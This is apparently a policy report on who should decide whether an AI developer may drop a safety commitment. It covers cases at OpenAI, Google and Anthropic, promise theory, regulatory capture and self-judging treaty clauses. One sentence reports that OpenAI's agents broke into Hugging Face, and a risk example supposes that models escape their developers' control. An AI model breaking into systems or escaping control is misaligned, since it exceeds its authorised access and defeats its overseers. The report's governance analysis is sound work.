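# Who should judge whether an AI developer may abandon a safety commitment

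## Safety commitments and the ways developers abandon them

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to do or not do something in order to limit serious harm from its AI systems. Developers have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, set aside computing power for safety research, and withhold any model they cannot make safe. Most of these promises are voluntary. Since 2023, several developers have weakened or dropped some of theirs, sometimes for defensible reasons. AI changes every few months, so a promise about it can be pointless or even harmful by the time the developer has to act on it. But a developer that wants to drop a promise usually benefits if its reasons are accepted, so it matters who decides whether they are good enough. In this report, a waiver is a decision that a developer may stop keeping a commitment, either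 in one case or permanently, and the arbiter is the person or body that decides whether a waiver is justified.

### Where developers make their promises

Developers make most of their commitments on the gravest risks in safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will assess and contain those risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that common elements include capability thresholds (levels of AI ability that trigger further safeguards), protection against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and safeguards on deployment.

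The typical promise is therefore conditional. If a model has a certain capability, the developer will take certain precautions before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases such a model outside the company. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified safeguards and security controls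 that match the danger.

Governments turned this practice into a common pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, each company agrees to publish a safety framework and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model.

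The Seoul text also lets companies revise their approach to the strictest promise in the field, and provides no arbiter. Because the science is young, their approaches "may evolve", but a company that changes its approach must publish the change and its reasons. Each company must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether it keeps to its framework.

Legislators have since built on the frameworks in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major developers to publish a framework and stick to it. Developers still write their own frameworks and can change them.

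### Four ways out

A developer can abandon a safety commitment in several ways, which leave different evidence. It can break the commitment without changing its text, amend the text, interpret a term or threshold more narrowly, or invoke an escape clause, which sets out when the developer need not keep the commitment.

The closest case on record to an open breach concerns computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, and promised to devote to this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly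 turned down its requests for chips. One of them said the company never explained how to count the 20%, which might have meant 5% a year or next to nothing until the fourth year.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. In a letter answering five US senators that summer, it said it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. It added that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also reserved the compute for aligning superintelligent systems, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can argue that it has not literally broken the promise. Kahn's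 sources still describe a breach in the everyday sense, because OpenAI departed from the promise while it still stood and announced no change.

Amendment is more visible, but sometimes only slightly. Google's AI principles, which its chief executive Sundar Pichai first outlined in 2018, included vows not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. On 4 February 2025 the company posted a revised version without them, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day. Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred to a blog post that did not mention the promises. That post, Google's *Responsible AI*, cited a global competition for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and argued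 that democracies should lead. A reader of the post would have had to compare the old principles with the new to learn what change this reasoning was meant to explain.

A developer can also abandon a commitment without changing its text, by reinterpreting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards for that level, including some against misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards. Nolan reported that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had complied. OpenAI read the framework as requiring these safeguards only when strong cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range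 autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and it believed the model lacked that autonomy.

The phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of safeguards beside it carries no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI explained the interpretation that permitted the release in the safety report accompanying the model, so the public received both at the same time. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

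With an escape clause, the developer writes the exit into the promise beforehand. OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025 contains one. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and so limit how much good its own safeguards can do. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release. It must also assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to validate that claim. These are real conditions, and the duty to go public is more than Google took on when it amended its principles. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions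 have been met, which makes this what lawyers call a self-judging clause.

Breach and reinterpretation are difficult cases for an arbiter because the developer doesn't ask for anything. A company that believes or claims it is complying has no reason to request a waiver. Vague thresholds make compliance easier to claim, since a developer can do a good deal under words like "severe" or "acceptable" before anyone has to admit a departure. An arbiter who waits for requests will therefore see amendments and invoked clauses but miss breaches and reinterpretations.

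### Changed circumstances and efficient breach

Developers who give reasons for abandoning a commitment usually offer one of two, and often combine them. The first is changed circumstances, the claim that the facts on which the promise rested no longer hold. The second is efficient breach, the claim that breaking the promise does more good than keeping it, even after compensating those who lose by the breach.

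When a developer says circumstances have changed, an outsider can check records to see what it assumed when it made the promise and whether that assumption is now false. Google's appeal to geopolitics can be tested this way, though rivalry between states over AI was not new in 2025, and an arbiter would want to know why a promise about weapons had ever depended on its absence. OpenAI gave a similar reason for rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's explanation that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the concerns in it were theoretical. But a promise about what to do when a model becomes dangerous is meant for the time when the danger is real, so the danger becoming real cannot by itself release the developer. The developer has a better reason to revise the promise if the danger has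 taken a form it did not foresee. OpenAI argued something close to this, and was adding safeguards at the time.

The idea of efficient breach comes from the economic analysis of contracts. Suppose a seller agrees to sell a machine for $100 to a buyer who values it at $120, and someone else then offers $150. If the seller breaks the contract, takes the $150 and pays the first buyer $20 for the lost gain, the buyer is no worse off, the seller keeps $130 instead of $100, and the machine goes to the person who values it most. The argument works because someone can calculate the buyer's loss and the seller pays it.

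Neither condition holds for a safety commitment. Dropping one does harm mostly by raising the chance of a disaster, and nearly everyone bears that risk. A disaster at the lower end of OpenAI's definition of severe harm might cost $200 billion. If dropping a safeguard raises its probability by one in a thousand, the expected loss is $200 million, which a large developer might outweigh with benefits elsewhere. If the increase is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $2 billion. No existing test can reliably tell these two cases apart. The benefits are just as hard to estimate when they are what a safety-minded company might achieve by staying ahead of less careful rivals, because that depends on what the rivals would otherwise have done. The developer has the best evidence on both the risks and the benefits, but it profits from dropping the commitment. It also does not compensate the public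 for the added risk.

OpenAI's escape clause combines the two pleas. The first question is whether a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards. This is a question of changed circumstances, and outsiders can investigate it. The second is whether OpenAI could then relax its own safeguards without meaningfully adding to the overall danger. This is a question about marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose, and it has all the difficulties of efficient breach. An arbiter who confirms the rival's release but trusts OpenAI's estimate of marginal risk leaves the harder question unchecked.

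### A promise to everyone

In ordinary morality, only the person to whom a promise was made can release the promisor from it. If Ann promises to drive Ben to the airport, Ben can release her, but his sister cannot, and Ann cannot release herself, however good her reasons for staying at home. If her child falls ill, she may have an excuse for breaking the promise, but she still owes Ben an explanation.

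Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, but several of the leading accounts give this power a central place. David Owens, in *A Simple Theory of Promising* (2006), argues that a promise gives the promisee a kind of authority over the promisor's conduct, which people have an interest in holding for its own sake. Seana Shiffrin, in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (2008), argues that the promisor transfers to the promisee the right to decide whether the promisor may do something other than what was promised. Joseph Raz, in *Promises and Obligations* (1977), argues that a promise both adds a reason to perform and excludes some of the opposing reasons from counting, so a promisor who simply weighs everything afresh on the day has not treated the promise as binding. On that view, a plea of efficient breach is suspect even if the promisor has calculated the costs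 and benefits correctly. Shiffrin also objects to efficient breach in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), arguing that a promisor morally owes performance and may not substitute payment just because it suits her.

A pledge to the public has no single promisee who can release the developer from it. If every member of the public is a promisee, release would require everyone's consent, and one refusal would block it. If the public is the promisee as a body, it has no procedure for consenting unless a government consents on its behalf. The British and South Korean governments secured and announced the Seoul commitments, so they might claim standing to do this, but the text doesn't give them the power to release anyone.

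The people who relied on a pledge could also judge whether the developer may abandon it. After Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, the blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the company's earlier promises, and that on a previous occasion some had made major life decisions based on what they understood it to have promised. Those people have a grievance, but they are a small and unusual group, some of them with careers in the industry. Their consent would hardly settle the matter for the far larger number of people who would bear the risk and have never heard of the pledge.

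A developer that wins trust by using the words "commit" and "undertake", as the companies do in the Seoul text, cannot reasonably claim a weaker meaning when the promise becomes hard to keep. It may say that it only stated an intention, which anyone can change, and the Seoul text gives this defence some support by saying that approaches may evolve. But a pledge that its maker may cancel at will is not binding. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that whoever can bind himself can also release himself, so a person bound only to himself is not bound.

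A good reason for breaking a promise doesn't undo the breach. Oliver Habryka, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic was right to abandon a policy he considered unworkable, but that it should still answer for breaking its promise. This seems correct, and it means the arbiter has to decide whether a developer may go ahead and also receive the explanation that an ordinary promisee would have received.

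### What an arbiter has to decide

A dispute over a waiver raises three separate questions: what the facts are, whether they justify a waiver, and who has the authority to grant one. These questions are easy to confuse, and OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is a useful case for distinguishing them.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires it to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at that level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security controls. By 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*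 (2026), it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, while some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls. It also intended to "evolve" the framework. On 3 September it released Astra, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026) as its first model to reach the Critical level, with significantly strengthened protections.

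Whether OpenAI needed a waiver depends on facts and wording: whether Astra had reached the threshold on 7 August or had only come too close to exclude it, whether the new controls met the Critical standard that the framework demands, and whether OpenAI had specified them before the work continued. If the answers favour the company, it kept its promise. If they do not, someone has to judge whether stricter controls and a partial pause were a good enough substitute for the promised halt. More testing would inform that judgement but not settle it, because it concerns how much risk is worth running for what benefit. Even a correct judgement would not show who had the right to make it. An outside laboratory might establish exactly what Astra could do but have no right to release OpenAI from its promise, while a legislature might have that right but not know what the model could do.

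Six candidates could fill the role of arbiter, alone or in combination:

- The developer itself can decide, through the executives and safety staff who know its models best.
- The board of directors can decide, since it has legal power over the executives and can replace them.
- A mission trust, a body of people without a financial stake in the company who are there to protect its stated purpose, can decide directly or through the directors it elects.
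- Independent auditors and evaluators can examine the developer's evidence from outside, so far as the developer or the law gives them access.
- Government bodies, such as AI safety institutes and regulators, can decide on the public's behalf where legislation gives them the power.
- Courts can decide when someone with the right to sue brings a broken commitment before them.

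## Four tests of a good judge: independence, expertise, speed and resistance to capture

A company's own executives and a court have little in common, so comparing them as arbiters requires standards that apply to both. Four tests cover most of what matters: independence, expertise, speed and resistance to capture. These tests often conflict, so improving an arbiter on one can make it worse on another.

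### What each test measures

An arbiter is fully independent of a developer if the developer cannot appoint it, remove it or control its pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited, that an auditing firm should not rely on any one client for a material part of its revenue, and that its fee should not depend on its findings. In other industries "material" typically means 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may struggle to stay below that. Brundage and colleagues also consider a fixed fee insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. That expectation has caused recurring trouble in other industries where companies choose their own auditors, so a developer's power to rehire an arbiter matters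 as much as its power to appoint it.

Expertise is the ability to judge the question correctly, which takes both skill and access to confidential evidence. Even an excellent evaluator cannot tell what a model would do without its safeguards if they can use only the public version. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far auditors can make up for poor access with more test queries or more computing power. They trained neural networks to do three auditing jobs with varying amounts of access, queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. But access to the model's inner workings was decisive in a second experiment, which tested whether an auditor could detect if a developer had reported a model's real answer or swapped in its answer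 to a different input. Both experiments used small models the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, an arbiter faces much the same problem as the auditor in the second experiment if the developer supplies the evidence and wants a particular verdict.

Outside investigators can have poor access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. These terms limited what the investigators could establish, however skilled they were.

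Speed is the time it takes to reach a usable decision, counted from the developer's request or from the discovery of a possible breach. A decision is usable if people can act on it and it still applies to the model in question. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. A delay also has the same effect as a refusal if the developer has to wait for the answer, or as a waiver if it may carry on in the meantime.

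An arbiter resists capture if it stays independent over time. Anyone can check its independence on the first day by reading its contract or charter, but capture may take years, so an outsider has to predict it from the pressures on the arbiter or infer it from a long run of decisions. An arbiter can pass the first check and still be captured later. Members of "independent" US agencies, for example, served staggered terms, and a president could dismiss them only for cause. Yet the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), cited evidence that presidents typically controlled policy at these agencies by the end of their first term, partly because they appointed people with predictable views.

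### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known theory of capture in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese explain his reasoning in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A regulation may be worth a lot to a few firms but cost each voter very little, so the firms have good reason to lobby, donate and follow the details, while most voters have little reason to find out about it. Politicians respond to whoever will reward or punish them. Stigler concluded that regulation "as a rule" serves the industry it covers, for example by keeping out competitors. Sam Peltzman refined the theory in 1976, arguing that a regulator also wants support from consumers, so the industry gets only part of what it wants.

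Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that US states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were shorter, which is where trucks competed most with trains. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But states with long railway journeys may have had fewer people, which makes heavy trucks less dangerous. Within a few years of his article, the United States began deregulating airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if regulation existed to protect the firms in those industries.

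Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people allege capture far too readily. They want anyone who alleges it to show what the public interest was, in terms that others can dispute; that policy moved away from it and towards a special interest; and that the special interest deliberately brought about an appreciable part of the move. A letter of 1892 that scholars have often quoted as proof of capture fails this test because, as Carpenter and Moss point out, it contains only a prediction. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older.

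They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Both points apply to waivers. An arbiter that usually sides with developers may have come under their influence, or the developers may usually be right. An arbiter under some industry influence may also still be better than no arbiter.

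*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, attributes a greater risk of capture in AI to rapid innovation, an information gap between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. It adds that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the companies, which have a stake in the outcome. This puts the tests of expertise and resistance to capture in conflict, because an arbiter that learns about AI mainly from developers may also come to see the risks as they do.

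Groups other than developers could also capture an arbiter. Carpenter and Moss accept that trade unions or activists can pull regulation away from the public interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names other groups whose incomes AI could threaten, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. An arbiter under their influence might refuse waivers for reasons unrelated to safety. A government that wants a model for its armed forces, or large customers whose business depends on the next release, could push an arbiter to grant waivers. People committed to stopping AI or speeding it up might choose an arbiter that shares their views, and so decide most cases before anyone has looked at the evidence.

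### The case for an outside judge

The argument for taking the decision away from the developer has four premises:

1. A developer gains from a waiver, while other people bear most of the added risk.
2. A party with that much at stake tends to judge in its own favour, even when it is sincere.
3. Even an unbiased party will be tempted to drop a promise once others have acted on it.
4. An outsider with different incentives and enough evidence would prevent more of these errors than it would add.

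Few people would dispute that developers gain from waivers. The claim that such an interest biases judgment is the basis of one of the oldest rules in law, that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Vermeule traces the rule to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code and to Bonham's Case of 1610, in which an English court held that a college of physicians with power to punish unlicensed doctors could not be both judge and party. Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule in *Leviathan*. Everyone presumably acts for their own benefit, so "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause", and even if one party were fit to judge, the other would have an equal claim to do so. A developer ruling on its own waiver is close to the central case the rule covers, because it is a party to the dispute and stands to gain or lose money from the result.

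The claim about promises comes from an economics paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that a policymaker who always does what is best at the moment can achieve less than one who is bound by a rule. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. The government announces that it will never build flood defences there, and if people believed it, they would stay away. But they foresee that once houses are standing, protecting them will be worth the cost and the government will build the defences, so they build the houses. The announced plan was the best one available, but the government had no reason to carry it out once the houses were there. Economists call this time inconsistency.

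A simplified version of their model shows the error. Let x be what the public does first, y the policy the government then chooses, and S(x, y) how well society does. A government that decides late treats x as fixed and chooses y so that ∂S/∂y = 0. But x depends on the policy people expect, so the best rule satisfies ∂S/∂y + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dy) = 0. The added term is the effect on society of people acting in anticipation of the policy, which a government that decides late ignores. The problem arises even if the government has good aims, knows all the facts and cares about the distant future.

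A developer can be in the same position. Say it promises to halt work on any model that reaches a dangerous threshold, and legislators put off a law because of that promise. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the legislators have already waited, and keeping the promise can no longer influence that choice. Dropping it may then look best even to a developer that counts everyone's interests equally. If legislators expect this, they won't rely on the promise, so a developer that wants to be believed has its own reason to let someone else decide whether it may drop the promise. The flood plain analogy is imperfect, because a halt would still make the world safer at that point. Time inconsistency undermines only the part of a promise's value that comes from its effect on other people's plans.

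Delegation is one remedy, and economists have studied it most closely for central banks. A government can lower unemployment for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. Once people expect the extra inflation, it raises prices without creating jobs. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about controlling inflation than society does. The extra weight on inflation should be large but finite, because a banker who cared about nothing else would let employment swing too far after a large shock. By analogy, whoever judges a waiver request should care more about keeping the promise than the developer does when it asks for the waiver, but should still be willing to grant one when circumstances have changed enough.

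Giving the arbiter the right instructions may be better still. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, the economist Lars Svensson found that a central bank that shares society's priorities and has a suitably low inflation target can do better than Rogoff's strict banker, whose priorities make employment needlessly unstable. For waivers, this favours writing a good mandate over searching for stern arbiters. Either way, delegation works only if the developer cannot take the decision back when it dislikes the answer.

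### Objections to an outside judge

The premise that an outsider would prevent more errors than it adds is the weakest of the four. Outsiders know less, and Vermeule argues that this is because people with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to learn about it. Public law often accepts a biased judge in order to get an informed one. US judges rule first on requests that they step aside for bias, partly because a second judge would not know the case. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then rule on the charges, although a college of physicians had lost on much the same point in Bonham's Case. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) applies the objection to governments, which it describes as short of technical expertise and slow to respond. It argues that advocates of government control must show that governments would do better, not just that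 AI companies have failings.

That demand is fair, but it applies equally to those who would leave the decision with developers. Better access can also narrow an outsider's disadvantage in knowledge, but it doesn't change a developer's incentives. As a compromise, Vermeule suggests leaving the decision with the informed party and limiting the damage some other way. The framers of the US Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members, but required a two-thirds vote. A developer might likewise keep the power to grant itself a waiver if it had to meet a higher standard of proof or faced a penalty for being wrong.

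Outside judges also have an incentive to refuse or delay waivers. An auditor that approves a waiver will be blamed if a disaster follows. If it blocks a safe model, the developer loses revenue and some patients may wait longer for a treatment, but the auditor loses nothing and few people will ever learn of the mistake. Alexander Hamilton made a related point about delay when he defended the US president's power to pardon rebels without waiting for the legislature, writing that "the loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." This incentive is a good reason to make arbiters explain their refusals and meet deadlines. It doesn't show that developers would judge better, because they suffer little of the harm from a wrongly granted waiver and so are biased towards granting one.

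An outsider may also lack legitimacy, since nobody elected the auditing firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, which would get its legitimacy from a government's final approval of its standards. This would help, but it would give the government part of the authority, and the government's own independence would need testing.

Every possible judge may have some interest in the outcome, since everyone is exposed to the dangers of AI and most governments want their own AI industry to succeed. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) describes how courts handle this problem. If every available judge has the same disqualifying interest, none of them has to step aside. But the candidates for judging a waiver have different interests. A company that would earn billions from a release has far more at stake than an auditor on a fixed fee, so the rule against judging one's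 own cause can still help to choose between them.

### How the tests conflict: an invented example

A small model shows why no single test can settle the choice. All of its numbers are invented, and the units of loss are arbitrary. Let p be the chance that a requested waiver is justified. The arbiter grants a justified waiver with probability a and an unjustified one with probability b. A wrong refusal costs H, a wrong grant costs F, and each week of delay to a justified waiver costs D. If the arbiter takes t weeks, then:

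Expected loss = p(1 − a)H + (1 − p)bF + p·a·D·t

The first term is the loss from wrong refusals, the second from wrong grants and the third from delay. More independence should lower b, more expertise should raise a and lower b, and more speed lowers t. The table uses H = 30, F = 40 and D = 0.2.

| Arbiter | a | b | t (weeks) | Loss at p = 0.3 | Loss at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
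| Auditor | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Court | 0.60 | 0.15 | 100 | 11.4 | 20.4 |

If three in ten requests are justified, the auditor does best, because the developer approves 70% of the unjustified ones. If eight in ten are justified, the developer does slightly better than the auditor, because there are few unjustified requests to stop and the auditor rejects a fifth of the justified ones. The two tie when about 76% of requests are justified. The court wrongly approves the fewest requests, but when eight in ten are justified, delay accounts for nearly half of its loss. It does better than the auditor only if about one in ten requests or fewer are justified.

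The best judge therefore depends on how often waivers are justified, which is disputed. Someone who thinks developers wrote their early commitments in ignorance will put p high, while someone who thinks commercial pressure explains most departures will put it low. Past cases cannot easily settle the dispute, because people would first have to agree on which waivers were justified, and the record is incomplete. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, includes a case in which a developer removed a commitment to delete model weights. The developer had announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments as a class, but had not mentioned this one.

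In this example, someone with no firm view of p has a reason to prefer the auditor, because its loss stays between 7 and 8 whatever p is, while the developer's ranges from 0.6 to 28. But this advantage depends on the auditor staying independent. If developers gradually win it over and b rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its loss at p = 0.3 increases from 7.7 to 16.1, and the public may trust it as much as before.

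The model also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects a lenient judge will ask for more waivers, including bad ones, so p partly depends on who decides. The model doesn't cover developers that breach or reinterpret a commitment without asking, or appeals, which would correct some errors but take more time. It treats a wrong grant as only slightly worse than a wrong refusal, although a developer can usually apply again after a refusal and nobody can undo a catastrophe. If the loss from a wrong grant is 400 instead of 40, the developer does better than the auditor only when more than about 97% of requests are justified.

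## The developer as its own judge

Developers already judge most of their own waivers. They write their commitments, interpret them and decide when an escape clause applies. States have long used similar "self-judging" clauses in treaties, which let them decide for themselves when their security excuses them from a promise. International courts have had to determine how far that right goes, and their rulings provide the most precise definition of such a clause.

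### Self-judging clauses in international law

A clause is self-judging if it lets the party that owes a duty decide whether the conditions for escaping that duty are met. Such clauses differ in how much of that decision a court may review.

Sometimes a court cannot review a party's judgment about its own obligations at all. When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it excluded disputes about its domestic affairs "as determined by the United States of America". France made a similar reservation. In the *Norwegian Loans* case of 1957, Norway invoked France's reservation, as the rule of reciprocity allowed, and the court declined to hear France's claim. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht went further in a separate opinion, arguing that France had never validly accepted the court's jurisdiction, because a party that may decide whether it has a legal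 obligation has not taken one on. Hobbes made a similar point about people who bind only themselves.

Other clauses allow review of whether the party acted in good faith. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), a treaty let France refuse to hand over a judicial file if it considered that doing so would harm its essential interests. The court held that France had wide discretion but had to use it in good faith and for the reasons the treaty allowed. It accepted the refusal but found that France had broken the treaty by not telling Djibouti its reasons.

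A clause with objective conditions is not self-judging, because a court decides for itself whether they are met. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the treaty exempted measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, with no mention of what the party considered necessary. The court ruled that mining Nicaragua's harbours had not been necessary.

The best-studied clause mixes these types. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances that include war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades states disagreed about whether anyone could review a state's use of the clause. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel first ruled on this in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019),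 after Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian road and rail freight on its way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine its reasons, and the United States, as a third party, also argued that only Russia could judge the matter.

The panel treated the parts of the clause differently. It would decide for itself, as an objective question, whether there was an emergency. Russia could define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they were genuine. Russia could also judge what was necessary to protect those interests, as long as the link between the measures and the interests was not implausible. Russia won on all these points because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014.

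A state can lose even under this light review. In 2020 another panel applied the same test to Saudi Arabia, which had cut ties with Qatar. The panel accepted measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the country's refusal to prosecute a pirate television service. In 2022, panels rejected the US claim that an emergency justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never took effect.

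A reviewer that the parties can disable offers little protection, and AI developers usually face no reviewer at all. A developer may write objective conditions into its safety framework, but if no outsider has the power to apply them, the developer decides for itself whether they are met, much as the American reservation of 1946 let the United States decide which disputes were domestic and therefore outside the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

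### How Anthropic's exits widened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included an exception since its first version. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 wording, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example given was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help in the defence. The October 2024 version set a much lower bar. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government for regulation.

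In the 2024 clause, Anthropic justified the exit on the grounds that its own extra risk would be small in such a case. That is true for some dangers but not for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has a 1% chance. If the danger is a terrorist looking for help, the terrorist will use whichever model has no safeguards, so Anthropic's model may add almost nothing. But if the danger is that each model might escape its own developer's control, and the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or 5.95%. Anthropic's model then adds 0.95 percentage points, almost as much as the full point it would add without the rival. Anthropic had therefore assumed that its marginal risk would be small, which is what an arbiter would most want to examine.

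The exit clause was in a footnote, where readers could easily miss it. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most people took this as a promise to pause if the measures were not ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will at least maintain its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Protecting model weights from theft by the most capable states is only an industry-wide recommendation.

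This also reversed the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them, but it now starts from weaker ones and needs a reason to add more, such as evidence that its competitors are doing the same. When the evidence is unclear, as it often will be, the default is now to proceed rather than to be cautious.

### The dispute over version 3.0

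Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Judged as a changed-circumstances plea, its argument relied on a forecast. The 2024 clause already applied if the forecast came true, so Anthropic needed another reason to drop the pledge before then.

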